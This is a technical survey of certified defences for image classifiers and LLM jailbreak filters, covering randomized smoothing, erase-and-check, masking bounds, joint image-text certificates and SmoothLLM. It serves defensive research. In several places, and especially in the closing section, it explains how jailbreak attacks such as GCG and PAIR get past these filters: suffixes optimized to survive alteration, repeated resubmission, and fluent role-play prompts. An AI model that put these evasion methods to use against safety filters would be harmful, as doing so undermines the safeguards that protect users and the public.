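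The threshold of one half is cautious when there are many labels. If the winner has 60 percent of the vote and no other label has more than 10 percent, the winner could lose its majority and still come first. The full theorem allows for this by including the runner-up's share $p_B$:

$$r = \frac{s}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

In this case, with $s = 0.5$, it gives a radius of 0.38 instead of 0.13.

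The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it works for networks of any size or design. Without such assumptions, however, the vote shares alone cannot establish a radius larger than $r$, because a classifier with the flat boundary would have the same shares and change its label just beyond $r$. A real network may withstand larger changes, but proving that would require knowing more about the network.

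### From a sample to a radius

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label. From the count they compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9 percent confidence, and put this bound into the formula. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure gives no certificate.

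If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius at $s = 0.5$ is 1.15, almost the same as before. With only 100 copies, 99 of which agree, the bound drops to about 0.91 and the radius to 0.67.

Even perfect agreement can't certify an unlimited radius. All $n$ copies agree with probability $p_A^n$, so the lowest value of $p_A$ that is still plausible at this confidence level satisfies

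$$p_A^n = 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_A = 0.001^{1/n}$$

For 100,000 copies this is about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about $3.8\,s$, or 1.9 when $s = 0.5$. A million copies would raise the limit only to about $4.3\,s$.

The arithmetic is the same as for a test in which every attack fails, but the conclusion is much stronger because the defender draws the noise and uses the sample only to estimate how the classifier responds to it. The theorem then covers every attacker who can't predict the noise. There is still a chance of at most 0.1 percent that an unlucky sample leads to a radius that is too large.

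The certificate applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a real system uses a limited number and abstains if the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change just inside the certified radius could bring the vote close to even and make the system abstain most of the time. An attacker could use such a change to stop the system from answering, but not to reliably get a wrong label.

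### More noise, larger radius, lower accuracy

The radius grows in proportion to the noise level $s$, but more noise also hides more of the picture from the classifier, so $p_A$ falls and more labels are wrong. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that get the right label and a certificate of at least that radius.

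| Noise level $s$ | Accuracy without attacks | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

These radii are small. A distance of 1 equals changing one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or about 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The image attacks that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues made on chat models in 2023 needed average distances from 0.86 to 3.9, and the limit on the altered panda photograph allowed a distance of up to about 24.

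The results in the table also depend on how the classifier was trained. Ordinary training doesn't include pictures this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training, and notes that the training can reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

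### Why image systems rarely used certificates

In 2023, Zou and colleagues wrote that the best defences against adversarial examples, including smoothing, were "almost never used in practice" because they take too much computation, make the system less accurate, and usually stop only a narrow set of attacks.

Computing time is still a problem. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, but only 0.15 seconds to label it with a vote of 100 copies. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) compared later methods and found times from 6 seconds to 52 minutes per picture. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues called smoothing "often too expensive for deployment".

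Some methods need fewer runs of the model, but they weaken the guarantee or restrict the network. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a test that needs only one run. Their guarantee is an average over future inputs. In their ImageNet experiment, at most 5 percent of all inputs should be ones that the test approves even though an attack has changed their label. That may be good enough when inputs arrive at random, but it is much less reassuring against jailbreaks, because the attacker also chooses the request and can look for one that the test wrongly approves. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces most of the noisy runs with a formula that treats part of the network as linear near the input. This is up to 494 times faster on small devices, but the certified radius then depends on how good that approximation is.

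Another option is to build a network whose output provably can't change quickly as its input changes. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Their certificates need no sampling and don't depend on chance. But on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 22.4 percent at a radius of 1 and accuracy without attacks was 41.0 percent, both lower than Cohen and colleagues achieved with smoothing in 2019.

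Smoothing has become much more accurate. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, before giving it to an ordinary classifier. This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71 percent, 14 points above the previous best, without retraining. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also trained the classifier to cope with the diffusion model's errors. They reached 74 percent at a radius of 0.5, 64 percent at 1 and 29 percent at 3, but they tested only 100 pictures, so the 74 percent could be off by about 9 points either way. Lei and colleagues tested 500 pictures and reached 64 percent at 0.5 and 51 percent at 1.

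Certifying larger radii still requires more noise, which lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues' classifier was right on 79 percent of clean pictures at the settings for radii up to 1.5, but on only 68 percent at the settings for radii of 2 or more. They needed more noise for the larger radii because they used 10,000 copies per picture, which can certify a radius of at most about $3.2\,s$. With $s = 0.5$ that is 1.6, so anything larger required $s = 1$.

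Better accuracy and faster chips do not widen the narrow set of attacks that a certificate covers. Rotating a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly care can still change thousands of pixel values by a large amount, which puts the result far outside any of these radii. Certified image defences have made less progress on this problem than on the other two.

### What has to change for language models

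Gaussian noise doesn't work for text because tokens are discrete. The defender can replace or hide random tokens instead, but the flat-boundary argument does not carry over directly. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that many altered texts have the same ratio of likelihoods under the original and attacked prompts. Finding the worst case therefore requires a different calculation.

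A chat model also has no fixed list of labels to vote on. A thousand altered prompts may produce a thousand different replies, with no majority. Voting therefore requires turning the output into a yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues suggest three: whether a detector labels the prompt harmful, whether the reply avoids beginning with "Sure", and whether a judge rates the finished reply safe.

The choice of question greatly affects how much computation certification takes. An image classifier or a detector can label a copy in one run, but a chat model must run once for every token it writes. If each reply is 300 tokens long, an ordinary answer takes 300 runs, and generating replies to 100,000 altered prompts takes 30 million. Certifying the detector's decision on the same number of copies takes 100,000 runs.

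## Can a filter for harmful prompts be certified?

A filter for harmful prompts can be certified, but only against limited changes to the prompt and often with major drawbacks. Attackers want the filter to label a harmful prompt as safe, and hardly anyone would try to make a harmless prompt look harmful. The certificate therefore only has to guarantee that the filter still catches harmful prompts after they have been changed. The simplest method takes advantage of this and needs no random noise.

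### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker may add up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defender runs a detector on the whole prompt, removes the last token, runs the detector again, and continues until $d$ tokens are gone. If the detector labels any of these versions harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

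For the proof, let $P$ be a harmful request that the detector flags, and let $\alpha$ be any suffix of at most $d$ tokens.

$$|\alpha| \le d \;\Rightarrow\; \text{removing the last } |\alpha| \text{ tokens of } P+\alpha \text{ gives } P$$

$$\text{the detector labels } P \text{ harmful} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the system rejects } P+\alpha$$

The guarantee holds whichever tokens the attacker chooses and however badly they confuse the detector. On any set of harmful requests, the system catches at least as large a share with a suffix added as the detector alone catches without one. A developer can therefore measure the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks.

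Kumar and colleagues tried two detectors. Llama 2, prompted to act as a safety filter, flagged 92 percent of 520 harmful requests. The other 8 percent get through even without a suffix. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they fine-tuned for the task, flagged all 120 harmful requests in its test set. These came from the same collection as its training examples, so the detection rate would probably be lower for requests from elsewhere.

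The erasing is essential. When the researchers adapted GCG to attack DistilBERT alone, 20-token suffixes cut its detection rate from 100 percent to zero.

### Checks and false alarms

For a suffix of up to $d$ tokens, the system makes $d+1$ checks, or 21 when $d = 20$. The number grows quickly if the attacker can insert tokens elsewhere, because the defender has to try every set of tokens that might be the attacker's. If the prompt has 50 tokens and up to three of them could be insertions at any positions, the number of checks is

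$$\binom{50}{0}+\binom{50}{1}+\binom{50}{2}+\binom{50}{3} = 1 + 50 + 1{,}225 + 19{,}600 = 20{,}876$$

The table compares the options for a prompt that has 50 tokens when it reaches the filter.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Most tokens added | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| At any positions | 3 | 20,876 |
| At any positions | 20 | about $10^{14}$ |

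Checking a prompt with DistilBERT on one graphics chip took 0.3 seconds when the attacker could insert a block of up to 30 tokens. When the attacker could scatter the tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds with two tokens to 28 seconds with six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens, but included this case to show that the method could handle one.

More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm, since one mistaken label is enough to reject a prompt. For example, removing the last five words of "How do I steal the show at a wedding?" leaves "How do I steal", which a detector might well label harmful. In tests with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the system wrongly rejected about 3 percent of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and about 2 percent with DistilBERT. DistilBERT did better partly because its training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts, labelled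 safe.

Even 2 percent is a lot for a commercial service. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, which have no certificate, would have refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. The two rates were measured on different kinds of prompts, but the difference is still large enough to matter.

Checking only some of the versions is faster, but the proof no longer holds, because one of the skipped versions may be the original request. A variant of the filter that checked a random 30 percent of the versions still caught more than 90 percent of the GCG suffixes in the researchers' tests.

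The guarantee covers only attacks that add text to the request. If the attacker replaces a word of the request, erasing cannot restore it. Erasing also doesn't help against a role-play in which the harmful request runs through the whole text. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested defences on six open-weight models with 100 jailbreaks collected from public sources, which they describe as fluent prompts with no removable part. The attack success rate was exactly the same no matter how many tokens erase-and-check removed.

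### Smoothing a detector

Randomized smoothing can certify a filter against attacks that replace tokens. Chen and colleagues run a detector on many randomly altered copies of the prompt and take the share labelled harmful as the smoothed score. The system rejects the prompt if this score reaches a threshold $\tau$. As before, $p_A$ is the score on the original prompt and $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the lowest possible score on an attacked version. A harmful prompt is certified if $p_{\text{adv}} \ge \tau$.

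They study two ways of altering a prompt $x$, both of which treat each token independently:

- **Masking** replaces a token with a blank with probability $b$ and otherwise leaves it alone.
- **Substitution** replaces a token with a different one with probability $b$, choosing at random from the rest of the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, so each possible replacement has probability $b/(|\mathcal{V}|-1)$.

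Another model may try to restore the original wording of a copy before the detector reads it. The proof still holds because it treats the restoring model and the detector as a single detector. The certificate covers changed tokens at fixed positions, but not insertions in the middle of a prompt, which erase-and-check can handle.

### The worst case is a knapsack problem

As with pictures, the guarantee has to hold for the worst detector that would give the same $p_A$. The texts it labels harmful have total probability $p_A$ when the copies come from the original prompt, and as little probability as possible when they come from the attacked one:

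$$\min_{0 \le h(z) \le 1} \sum_z h(z)\, p(z \mid x_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_z h(z)\, p(z \mid x) = p_A$$

Here $z$ is an altered text and $h(z)$ is the detector's harm score for it. Chen and colleagues recognised this as a version of the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag and may take part of an item. Each altered text is an item with weight $p(z \mid x)$ and value $p(z \mid x_{\text{adv}})$, and the bag must hold a total weight of exactly $p_A$ with the lowest possible total value. The best strategy is a greedy one, which takes the items with the lowest value per unit of weight first, and only part of the last item if the whole of it doesn't fit.

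There are far too many texts to sort one by one, but they fall into a few groups with the same ratio. Suppose the attacker changes one token, $b$ is 0.25, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. With substitution, only the token at the changed position matters:

| Token in the altered copy | Weight (from the original) | Cost (from the attacked prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| The original token | 75% | 0.0008% |
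| Some other token | 24.9992% | 24.9992% |
| The attacker's token | 0.0008% | 75% |

If $p_A$ is 90 percent, the worst detector first uses everything in the top row, which adds almost nothing to its score on the attacked prompt. The remaining 15 percentage points of weight come from the middle row, where each point adds one point to that score. The guaranteed score on the attacked prompt is therefore about 15 percent.

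As with images, $p_A$ alone can't give a better bound. The bound improves slightly if the detector outputs only yes or no, because it then can't take a fraction of an item.

### The bound for masking

Masked copies of the original prompt fall into two groups. Suppose the original and attacked prompts differ at $d$ positions. With probability $b^d$, masking blanks out all $d$ of them, and both prompts are equally likely to produce the resulting copy. Every other copy still shows the original token at one or more of those positions, so the attacked prompt has zero probability of producing it.

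The worst detector takes all the free copies first, which have a total weight of $1-b^d$. Anything beyond that must come from the shared copies at full cost, so

$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p_A - (1 - b^d)$$

If $p_A$ is at most $1-b^d$, the bound guarantees nothing.

With $b = 0.25$ and $d = 6$, $b^d$ is 1/4,096. Even if the detector labels every possible copy of the original prompt harmful, the guarantee is only that it labels at least one in 4,096 copies of the attacked prompt harmful. If it misses more than one in 4,096 copies of the original, there is no guarantee.

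Showing that $p_A$ is high enough takes a large sample. If all $n$ copies get the harmful label, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9 percent confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$, and this has to exceed $1 - 1/4{,}096$:

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln(1 - 1/4096)} \approx 28{,}000$$

One miss among those 28,000 copies would lose the certificate. Chen and colleagues use 99 percent confidence, which would take about 18,900 copies. Both figures assume a threshold close to zero. A realistic threshold requires more copies; Chen and colleagues used a million.

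Text is much harder to certify than pictures. With Gaussian noise and a threshold of one half, a picture can get a certificate when only 60 percent of its noisy copies agree. With text, if each token is masked with probability $b = 0.1$, even 90 percent agreement gives no guarantee against a single changed token. This is because the noisy copies of an original and an attacked picture overlap almost completely, while for masked text with $d$ changed tokens the overlap is only $b^d$.

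Substitution always certifies at least as much as masking for the same $p_A$, $b$ and threshold, because every text has some chance of coming from either prompt. The advantage nearly disappears with a large vocabulary, as the tiny percentages in the table suggest.

### A threshold of 1 in 22,000

A guaranteed score of 1/4,096 is useful only if the threshold is lower. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues give a threshold of $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for $b = 0.1$ and $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$ for $b = 0.25$. They can't have used the second value for their results, because with masking at $b = 0.25$ it would rule out any certificate for more than five tokens, and they report an average of 6.57. A threshold of $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ allows up to seven tokens, which fits that average, and Delattre and colleagues also attribute this value to Chen and colleagues. The system therefore has to reject a prompt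 if about 1 in 22,000 of its altered copies looks harmful.

The threshold comes from calculating how high the error rate could be when a test finds no errors. If the detector labels none of 100,000 altered copies of a harmless prompt as harmful, the true rate of such labels is below $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with 99 percent confidence. The researchers report no false alarms on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions. To achieve this, they told the detector to answer "safe" whenever a prompt was unclear or not explicitly harmful.

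That leaves very little room for error. Suppose a detector wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 garbled copies of a harmless question as harmful. Even this low error rate puts the smoothed score at more than 20 times the threshold, so the system rejects the question. Finding no such rejections in one set of chat questions is weak evidence that they would be rare among millions of users.

The low threshold also makes the filter require a lot of computation. If a prompt's score is at the threshold, 100,000 copies contain about 4.6 with a harmful label on average, and there is a 1 percent chance that they contain none. With many fewer copies, the system can't reliably determine which side of the threshold the prompt is on. Chen and colleagues argue that only the developer needs the large sample, and that after certification a user's prompt takes a small, fixed number of runs. But a small number of runs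 doesn't preserve the guarantee. If an attacked prompt has the guaranteed score of 1/4,096, a system that tests 100 copies has only a 2.4 percent chance of finding one labelled harmful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the small threshold requires a large sample and limits practical use.

### How many tokens the certificates cover

To certify against suffixes, Chen and colleagues added 50 arbitrary tokens to each prompt and altered only the tokens after a fixed point, which leaves the request itself readable. Rearranging the masking bound gives the certified radius:

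$$d \le \frac{\log(1 - p_A + \tau)}{\log b}$$

The table compares the largest radius this allows for a perfect detector at $\tau = 4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with the average radii they report for a detector built on Llama-3-8B.

| Chance $b$ of altering a token | Longest suffix masking can certify | Average with masking | Average with substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 6.57 | 6.41 |
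| 0.5 | 14 | 12.35 | 11.47 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The averages are close to the maximum, so a better detector would hardly help. The paper's main setting is $b = 0.25$, and its headline figure is the 6.41 for substitution. This figure is listed for GPT-4o in the abstract but for Llama-3-8B in the tables. Attacks usually use about 20 tokens. To cover that many at $b = 0.25$, the defender would have to set the threshold below one in a trillion. Alternatively, the defender could keep the threshold and raise $b$ to about 0.61.

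For changes anywhere in the prompt, the noise has to cover the request as well, and the radii are smaller. At $b = 0.1$, the average radius for GPT-4o was 2.02 edited tokens with substitution and 2.00 with masking, and for Vicuna-7B it was about 1. The average can't be much higher for short requests, since changing two or three words often makes a harmful request harmless. More noise lowers the average because it hides the few words that show the request is harmful. For Llama-3-8B with masking, it fell from 1.82 at $b = 0.1$ to 1.44 at $b = 0.25$.

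Longer prompts come close to the other limit, the maximum of seven. When the researchers repeated each request five times, so that the harmful words survived the masking more often, the average at $b = 0.25$ rose to 6.84.

The model that restores the wording also matters. The results above use a diffusion model for text, which learns to undo random changes to words. Replacing it with GPT-4o raised the average radius for masking from 1.82 to 2.76 edited tokens, but lowered the average suffix radius for substitution from 6.41 to 1.28. Substitution leaves no blanks to show which words changed, and GPT-4o rewrote too many, often replacing harmful words with harmless ones.

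### Why heavy noise leads back to erase-and-check

The last row of the suffix table has no limit because at $b = 1$ the noise replaces every token after the request. Nothing the attacker adds can reach the detector, and the masking bound becomes

$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p_A - (1 - 1^d) = p_A$$

Erase-and-check has the same guarantee, that the score on an attacked prompt is at least the score on the original. In practice, however, the smoothed detector must be given the point where the request ends, while erase-and-check tries every cut-off point within its limit.

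Chen and colleagues argue that an unlimited radius is undesirable, again because an instruction not to answer can make a harmful request harmless, and a filter that ignores the ending rejects it anyway. Few honest users would write such a prompt, so that mistake does little harm. The wedding question is a better reason for concern, because its ending makes an ordinary question harmless.

Even so, erase-and-check is the better choice against suffixes. It covers 20 tokens with 21 runs of the detector, while smoothing at $b = 0.25$ covers about 6 tokens with 100,000 runs. Smoothing is useful mainly for changes inside the request, where it covers only about two tokens.

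### Keeping a fixed number of words

Other certificates keep a fixed number $k$ of the prompt's $n$ words, chosen at random, instead of masking each word independently. If the attacker changes $d$ words, the chance that a copy keeps none of them is

$$\binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an attacker changes two words of a 20-word prompt, a copy that keeps 15 words at random has a 5 percent chance of containing neither changed word, and a copy that keeps five has a 55 percent chance. Keeping fewer words improves the bound but leaves the detector less text to classify. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies this method to classifying prompts as safe or harmful, using a model fine-tuned for the task, and chooses $k$, the number of words kept, by testing different values on a separate set of prompts.

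Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to keep the altered copies meaningful. A language model first removes the less important words. The method then keeps a random subset of what remains and replaces the other words with synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning, discards all but the largest group, and takes a vote. The bound on how far an attack can move the probability $p_c$ of a label has an extra factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

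$$|p_c(w) - p_c(w')| \le \gamma \left(1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right)$$

With GPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for the sentiment of film reviews (1.24 with plain masking), 3.51 for the topics of news articles (2.78) and 1.16 for maths problems (0.80). Wang and colleagues mention jailbreak defence in their abstract, but their main experiments don't include a jailbreak.

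These radii may not be worst-case guarantees. The procedure takes as an input a factor $\gamma$, which stands for how stable the model's predictions are when words change but the meaning doesn't. A value below 1 is valid only if it also holds for the attacked text, and an attacker will look for a text where it doesn't.

Replacing words with synonyms causes a further problem for the proof in the preprint *CluCERT* (2025). The proof treats the copies of the original and attacked texts as identical whenever they keep none of the changed words. That would be true if the method replaced the words it doesn't keep with blanks, but a synonym of the attacker's word will usually differ from a synonym of the original word. This step would still work against an attacker who can only swap words that share the same synonyms, which is a much weaker attack than a jailbreak suffix.

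### Pictures and text together

A filter for a model that accepts images has to withstand changes to the picture and the text at once. Separate certificates for the two are not enough, because each holds only if the other input stays the same. In an invented example, a smoothed score is 90 percent, the threshold is 50 percent, and the worst change to either the picture or the text alone lowers the score to 60 percent. The filter is certified against each change separately, but an attacker who makes both may push the score well below 50 percent.

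Delattre and colleagues prove a joint certificate for pictures and text. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to the picture, randomly substitute tokens in the text, and again look for the worst detector. For each noisy pair, they compare its probability under the attacked input with its probability under the original by dividing the first by the second. This ratio is the product of a ratio for the picture and a ratio for the text, and the worst detector labels a pair harmful if the product is below some cut-off $t$. A high ratio for one part can offset a low ratio for the other, so no separate cut-offs for pictures and text would select the same pairs.

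The picture actually makes the calculation easier. Gaussian noise varies continuously, so it breaks the ties between altered texts with the same ratio. For a picture change of size $r$ and a given change to the text, exactly one cut-off satisfies

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{r}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z)} + \frac{r}{2s}\right) = p_A$$

Here $z$ is an altered text, $x$ is the original text, $\gamma(z)$ is now the ratio for the text, and $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function from the certificate for pictures. A computer finds $t$ by repeatedly halving an interval. The lowest possible score is then

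$$p_{\text{adv}} = \sum_z p(z \mid x_{\text{adv}})\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{r}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z)} - \frac{r}{2s}\right)$$

If the text doesn't change, $\gamma(z)$ is always 1 and the result is the ordinary bound for pictures.

To test the method, the researchers chose 400 hateful memes that LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for images and text, labelled unsafe. It labelled both the text alone and the picture without the text safe. For such a meme, a proof that the separate labels are stable would not show that the label for the whole meme is stable.

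| Method | Average picture radius | Average suffix length |
|---|---|---|
| Picture noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint certificate loses little compared with the separate ones, but the picture change of 3.76 in the bottom row is for a suffix of one token, so the row doesn't mean that the certificate covers that change and a three-token suffix at the same time. The averages also come from only the 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate. With a picture change of 0.5 and a suffix of three tokens, at most 38 percent of the memes got a certificate, and with suffixes of five tokens or more, almost none did. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens.

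Certifying one meme with 10,000 noisy copies took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics chip. Delattre and colleagues use a score threshold of $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. If a meme's score were exactly at that threshold, there would be only about a 37 percent chance that at least one of 10,000 copies would be labelled unsafe, so a working filter would need more copies than were used for certification.

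They also attacked the smoothed classifier directly, on 20 examples. Within the certified limits, the attack raised the share of noisy copies labelled safe to about 74 percent. The guarantee held easily, because breaking it would have required a share above 99.995 percent. The same attack would have succeeded against a majority vote.

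## What do guarantees based on voting over altered prompts assume?

These guarantees assume that changing a few of a jailbreak's characters at random usually makes it fail. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing a small share of the characters in a GCG suffix often cut the attack success rate by more than a factor of ten. A few typos do much less harm to a request in ordinary English, so a defender can garble the whole prompt slightly and expect to damage the attack more than the request.

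### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM takes a vote, as randomized smoothing does, but it votes on responses that the chat model has written in full:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt, typically about ten.
2. In each copy, pick $q$ percent of the characters at random and replace each one with a random character from a set of 100.
3. Have the chat model respond to each copy.
4. Have a judge decide whether each response is a jailbreak.
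5. If more than half are jailbreaks, return one of those responses. Otherwise, return one of the others.

The replacements can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the system has no information about whether there is a suffix or where it begins. Robey and colleagues also tried inserting characters and replacing one continuous block.

Step 5 can return a response that the judge has labelled a jailbreak. This rule makes sense with the judge used for GCG, which checked for typical refusal phrases. It counted any response without one of those phrases as a jailbreak, including a normal answer to a normal question, and the system has to be able to return normal answers. If a judge could reliably recognise harm, the developer could block harmful responses directly.

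Without a defence, GCG suffixes succeeded 98 percent of the time on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama-2. SmoothLLM, using more than six copies and random replacements, reduced both rates to below 1 percent. Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's success rate only from 82 to 47 percent on Vicuna and from 50 to 25 percent on GPT-4.

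### The chance that the vote succeeds

The guarantee assumes that a suffix is *k-unstable*, which means that the attack fails if $k$ or more of the suffix's characters change, and works if fewer do. For a request $G$, a suffix $S$ and an altered suffix $S'$,

$$\text{the attack } G+S' \text{ fails} \iff d(S,S') \ge k$$

where $d$ counts the positions at which the two suffixes differ. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the changes in one copy break the attack. The copies are independent, so the vote works like a series of flips of a biased coin:

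$$P(\text{vote succeeds}) = \sum_{N/2 \,\le\, j \,\le\, N} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\; \alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

Here $j$ is the number of copies in which the attack breaks.

Suppose there are five altered copies of the prompt and each has an 80 percent chance of breaking the attack. The vote succeeds if at least three copies do so. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five copies doing so are 20.5, 41.0 and 32.8 percent, which add up to about 94 percent.

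To find $\alpha$, one needs the chance that at least $k$ of the random changes land in the suffix. If the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ are in the suffix, and the system changes $M$ of them, then

$$\alpha \approx \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)} \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i} \Big/ \binom{m}{M}$$

The exact formula also allows for the 1 percent chance that a replacement happens to be the same character. The attacked prompts for Llama-2 averaged 168 characters, with 96 in the suffix. Changing 10 percent means changing 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. $\alpha$ is then about 80 percent for $k = 8$, as in the example, and 99 percent for $k = 5$. But if the defender changes only 5 percent of the characters, which is eight, all of them have to be in the suffix to break an attack with $k = 8$, and $\alpha$ is about 1 percent.

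So the defender can't choose $q$ sensibly without some idea of $k$. More copies don't make up for a bad $q$, because voting helps only when $\alpha$ is above one half. If $\alpha$ is 40 percent, five copies stop the attack 32 percent of the time, and 101 copies stop it only about 2 percent of the time.

The proof also has a gap. Its assumption covers only changes to the suffix, with the request left intact, but the proof applies it to copies in which SmoothLLM has altered the request too. Altering the request could make the attack less likely to work, because the model may not understand a misspelt request, or more likely to work, because the model may not recognise it as harmful.

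Even if the assumption holds, the defence's 94 percent success rate is for a single submission. The system draws new random changes each time, so an attacker can send the same prompt again. After 12 tries, the chance that at least one attack has succeeded is about 51 percent.

The guarantee from Robey and colleagues holds only for attacks with the assumed property, although they call it a certificate. The knapsack calculation could provide a true certificate for random character changes, without assuming anything about the attack.

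### Attacks fade gradually

If suffixes were k-unstable, their success rate would drop to zero once enough characters had changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna. They took 500 harmful requests, generated attacks with GCG and PAIR, and measured how often the attacks still worked after different numbers of characters had changed. The success rate fell gradually, and they fitted it with a curve:

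$$\text{success rate after } i \text{ changes} \approx a\,e^{-bi} + c$$

A simple model explains the exponential shape. If an attack depends on a few critical characters, and each random change has the same chance $p$ of hitting one, the attack survives $i$ changes with probability $(1-p)^i$. The constant $c$ is the success rate that remains however many characters change.

The table gives the values of their fitted curves for GCG suffixes on Llama-2.

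| Characters changed | Scattered changes | One continuous block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| No limit | 1.3% | 4.3% |

Changing a block of characters does less damage than changing scattered ones because the block can miss the critical characters altogether. The curves are only rough, though. They should agree when no characters are changed, but one gives a success rate of 31 percent and the other 21 percent. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off higher, as one would expect of an attack that works through its meaning.

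Some of the remaining successful attacks may be errors by the judge. Robey and colleagues noticed that Llama-2 often answered badly garbled prompts by saying they made no sense. These replies contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so their judge counted them as jailbreaks.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the strict assumption with a weaker one. Once $k$ or more characters of the suffix have changed, the attack may still work, but with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The bound becomes

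$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, P(k \text{ or more suffix characters change})$$

In the example, each copy had an 80 percent chance of receiving enough changes. If 30 percent of the attacks altered that much still work, $\alpha$ may be as low as $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, and the guarantee for a vote over five copies drops from 94 to 61 percent. An attacker who submits the prompt twice would then have up to a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The defender could raise the guarantee to about 89 percent by using 101 copies. But if more than 37.5 percent of the altered attacks still worked, the bound on $\alpha$ would be below one half, and adding copies would drive the guarantee towards zero.

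The error that Kumarappan and Mehrotra found in the original assumption makes it too optimistic, although they call it overly conservative. A defender who assumes that every sufficiently altered attack fails will overestimate the protection.

Their own example is much more favourable than the 61 percent one. They set $\varepsilon$ at 5 percent and use the curve for scattered changes to find that $k$ must be at least 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix, they conclude that ten copies are enough to stop 95 percent of attacks, though their formula gives more than 99.9 percent.

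The 5 percent figure is an average over many attacks, so some attacks may survive alteration far more often. Suppose a defender tests 100 attacks. If each survives 5 percent of the alterations, the vote stops nearly all of them. But the average would also be 5 percent if 95 attacks never survived and the other five always did. Those five would beat the vote every time, however many altered copies it used, and an attacker who found one would have no reason to use any other.

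### Attacks built to survive alteration

GCG had no reason to find sturdy suffixes, because it scores each suffix exactly as written. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can look for a suffix that does well on average over the altered copies:

$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\mathcal{L}(Q)\big], \qquad Q \text{ a randomly altered copy of } G+S$$

A suffix that works only with its exact characters now gets a poor score. As with the other randomized defences, the averaging slows the search. An attacker can also skip the search and write the attack in plain language, which a model can usually read despite typos.

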